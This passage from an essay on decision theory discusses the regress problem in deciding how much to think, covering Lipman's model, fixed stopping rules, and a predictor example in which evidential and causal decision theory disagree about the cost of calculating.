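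Mongin does reply to people who dismiss the regress altogether. Some say that it has no bearing on whether optimizing is rational. He answers that a principle should give the same advice when applied to its own use, just as someone who values tolerance shouldn't promote it by killing the intolerant. Others say that real people can think through only a few levels. Mongin answers that such people may not be optimizing. An economist could insist that they optimize unconsciously at the higher levels, but would then have to say what the costs at those levels are.

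### What Lipman proved

Lipman reaches a more favourable conclusion by collecting the levels into one model. He starts with a set of acts and adds states to represent the person's uncertainty about them. He then adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, more states to represent the person's uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. He proves that if this goes on for long enough, it reaches a point where nothing is left to add. The model then includes every way the person could reduce their uncertainty, and all their uncertainty about each one.

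"Long enough" can mean going beyond every finite level. For example, a procedure might start with a calculation about the original acts, then do one about the procedures at the next level, then the level after that, without end. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, so it appears only once we have put all the finite levels together. Its addition brings new uncertainty, and the construction has to continue from there.

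The proof needs few assumptions. Adding an option to the model must not change how the person regards the existing options. There must also be a limit, possibly infinite, on how many separate sources of uncertainty a single calculation can draw on. Without this limit, there would always be more possible calculations than the states in the model could describe.

Lipman also assumes that people choose whatever seems best to them in the final model. He argues that nothing else could explain their choice, since the model already includes every further step they could take to improve their view of it. The theorist works through the levels to describe accurately what the person thinks their options are, and the person doesn't have to do the same.

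The result shows that people can consistently be described as having limited rationality and as choosing the best procedure given their own beliefs, which is what economists needed to use such models. It doesn't establish how long anyone should think or that their thinking is any good. The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not how to construct it, and it takes the person's view of their options as given, however mistaken. Someone who takes the $100 because they wrongly believe that testing the 500-digit number would take a year has chosen optimally in Lipman's sense.

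### Stopping at a fixed rule

Most people deal with the problem by adopting a rule, such as thinking for ten minutes and then going with their best guess. Mongin accepts that a rule can end the regress. For example, one could optimize up to some level and above that always keep the recommendation from the level below. But he adds that such a rule may be grossly inefficient, and one can fairly ask why the limit should be ten minutes and not five.

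Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Thinking Ahead*, try to derive a stopping point from the problem itself. Their investor can think in advance about what to do in each possible future. This takes only time, which delays the investment but lets the investor react faster later. If there are few possible futures, the investor should plan for all of them. If there are more, the investor should start with the most important and invest once the prospects look good enough. If there are overwhelmingly many, the investor should invest immediately on a best guess and think about each problem only when it arises. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud offer this as one way out of the regress. However, they found these rules by solving the investor's whole problem. An investor who had to work out whether the number of futures was overwhelming would need to do much of the thinking that the rule is supposed to avoid.

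A designer can sometimes prove that a rule is good enough without knowing the details of the case. Russell and Subramanian describe a program for machines whose deadline is unknown in advance. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and when time runs out it uses the best answer so far. On a machine that is four times as fast, this does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadline would have done on the original machine. So a fixed rule can replace an estimate of the deadline if the machine is four times as fast. The designer still has to find the best program for each of the fixed deadlines.

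A rule can be justified even if the person following it hasn't worked through the justification. This is a reply to a critic who could say that relying on such a proof, or on the good record of a ten-minute rule, is one more choice that needs justifying. If the rule reliably leads to good choices with little time or effort, that counts in its favour even for someone who follows it out of habit. The drawback is that rationality then depends partly on luck, because two people might follow the same rule for the same reasons and only one of them might live in a world where it works.

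### A cost that only evidential decision theory counts

So far, evidential and causal choosers have had no reason to disagree, because both count effort and delay among the consequences of thinking. Schwarz mentions that someone might also be rewarded or punished for calculating, but he sets aside these cases, in which the two kinds of chooser do disagree.

Suppose a predictor has put $100 in a person's account only if she expected them not to calculate before making a bet. Her predictions are 90% accurate, both for people who calculate and for people who don't. Calculating would improve the bet by $8 but take $2 worth of effort and cause a delay that costs $1, for a net gain of $5. The $100 is already in the account or not, and if it is there, the person keeps it whether or not they calculate.

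Under EDT, not calculating is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90, and calculating is worth 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15. Under CDT, if p is the person's credence that the money is there, not calculating is worth $100p and calculating is worth $100p + $5. CDT therefore favours calculating by $5, whatever p is.

| Effect of calculating | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Better bet | +$8 | +$8 |
| Effort | −$2 | −$2 |
| Delay | −$1 | −$1 |
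| Expected amount in the account | −$80 | 0 |
| Total | −$75 | +$5 |

The $80 is bad news about what is already in the account rather than an ordinary cost, since calculating doesn't take any money out. CDT therefore ignores it, while EDT counts it just as it counts the $3 of effort and delay. EDT recommends not calculating whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 52.5%.

Counting the costs of thinking as part of the outcome doesn't settle how much thinking is worth, because we still have to choose the probabilities. In Halpern and Pass's formula, the probability of each state doesn't depend on which program the agent chooses. If the states include whether the $100 is there, the formula gives CDT's answer rather than EDT's.

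Choosing a program in advance can remove the disagreement. Suppose a designer installs a program, and the predictor then examines it before deciding whether to leave the $100. The designer's choice affects the prediction, so both theories favour a program that doesn't calculate. If the predictor acted before the program was chosen, a designer who follows causal decision theory will install the program that calculates.

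The example also has to specify what counts as calculating. Someone who compares $90 with $15 has done some arithmetic. If the prediction covers any calculation at all, an evidential chooser who works out that they shouldn't calculate has already received the bad news. The example works as intended only if the prediction covers a particular piece of work, such as calculating the odds for the bet, and not the thinking that goes into deciding whether to do it.

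### What experiments could show

Experiments could help decide whether a particular person is better described as weighing the effort of thinking against the payoff or as working within a fixed limit. If people weigh effort against payoff, they should read more signals when the prize is larger. In the guessing example, if the prize rises from 1 to 10 and the effort per signal stays the same, the best policy is to wait until one digit is ahead by four instead of two. If the limit is a fixed amount of memory, as in Wilson's model, multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which automaton is best, so people should behave as before. Researchers could also measure how much people would pay to avoid a given amount of mental work, and use that figure to predict when they will stop in a different task. This would answer the objection that theorists can choose the costs of thinking to fit the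 behaviour.

The dispute about the $80 is different because evidential and causal theorists already agree on what an experiment would show. The predictor is 90% accurate, calculating improves people's results by $5 when the contents of the account are the same, and people who don't calculate leave with about $75 more on average. The theorists disagree about whether the $5 or the $75 should guide someone who is deciding whether to calculate.
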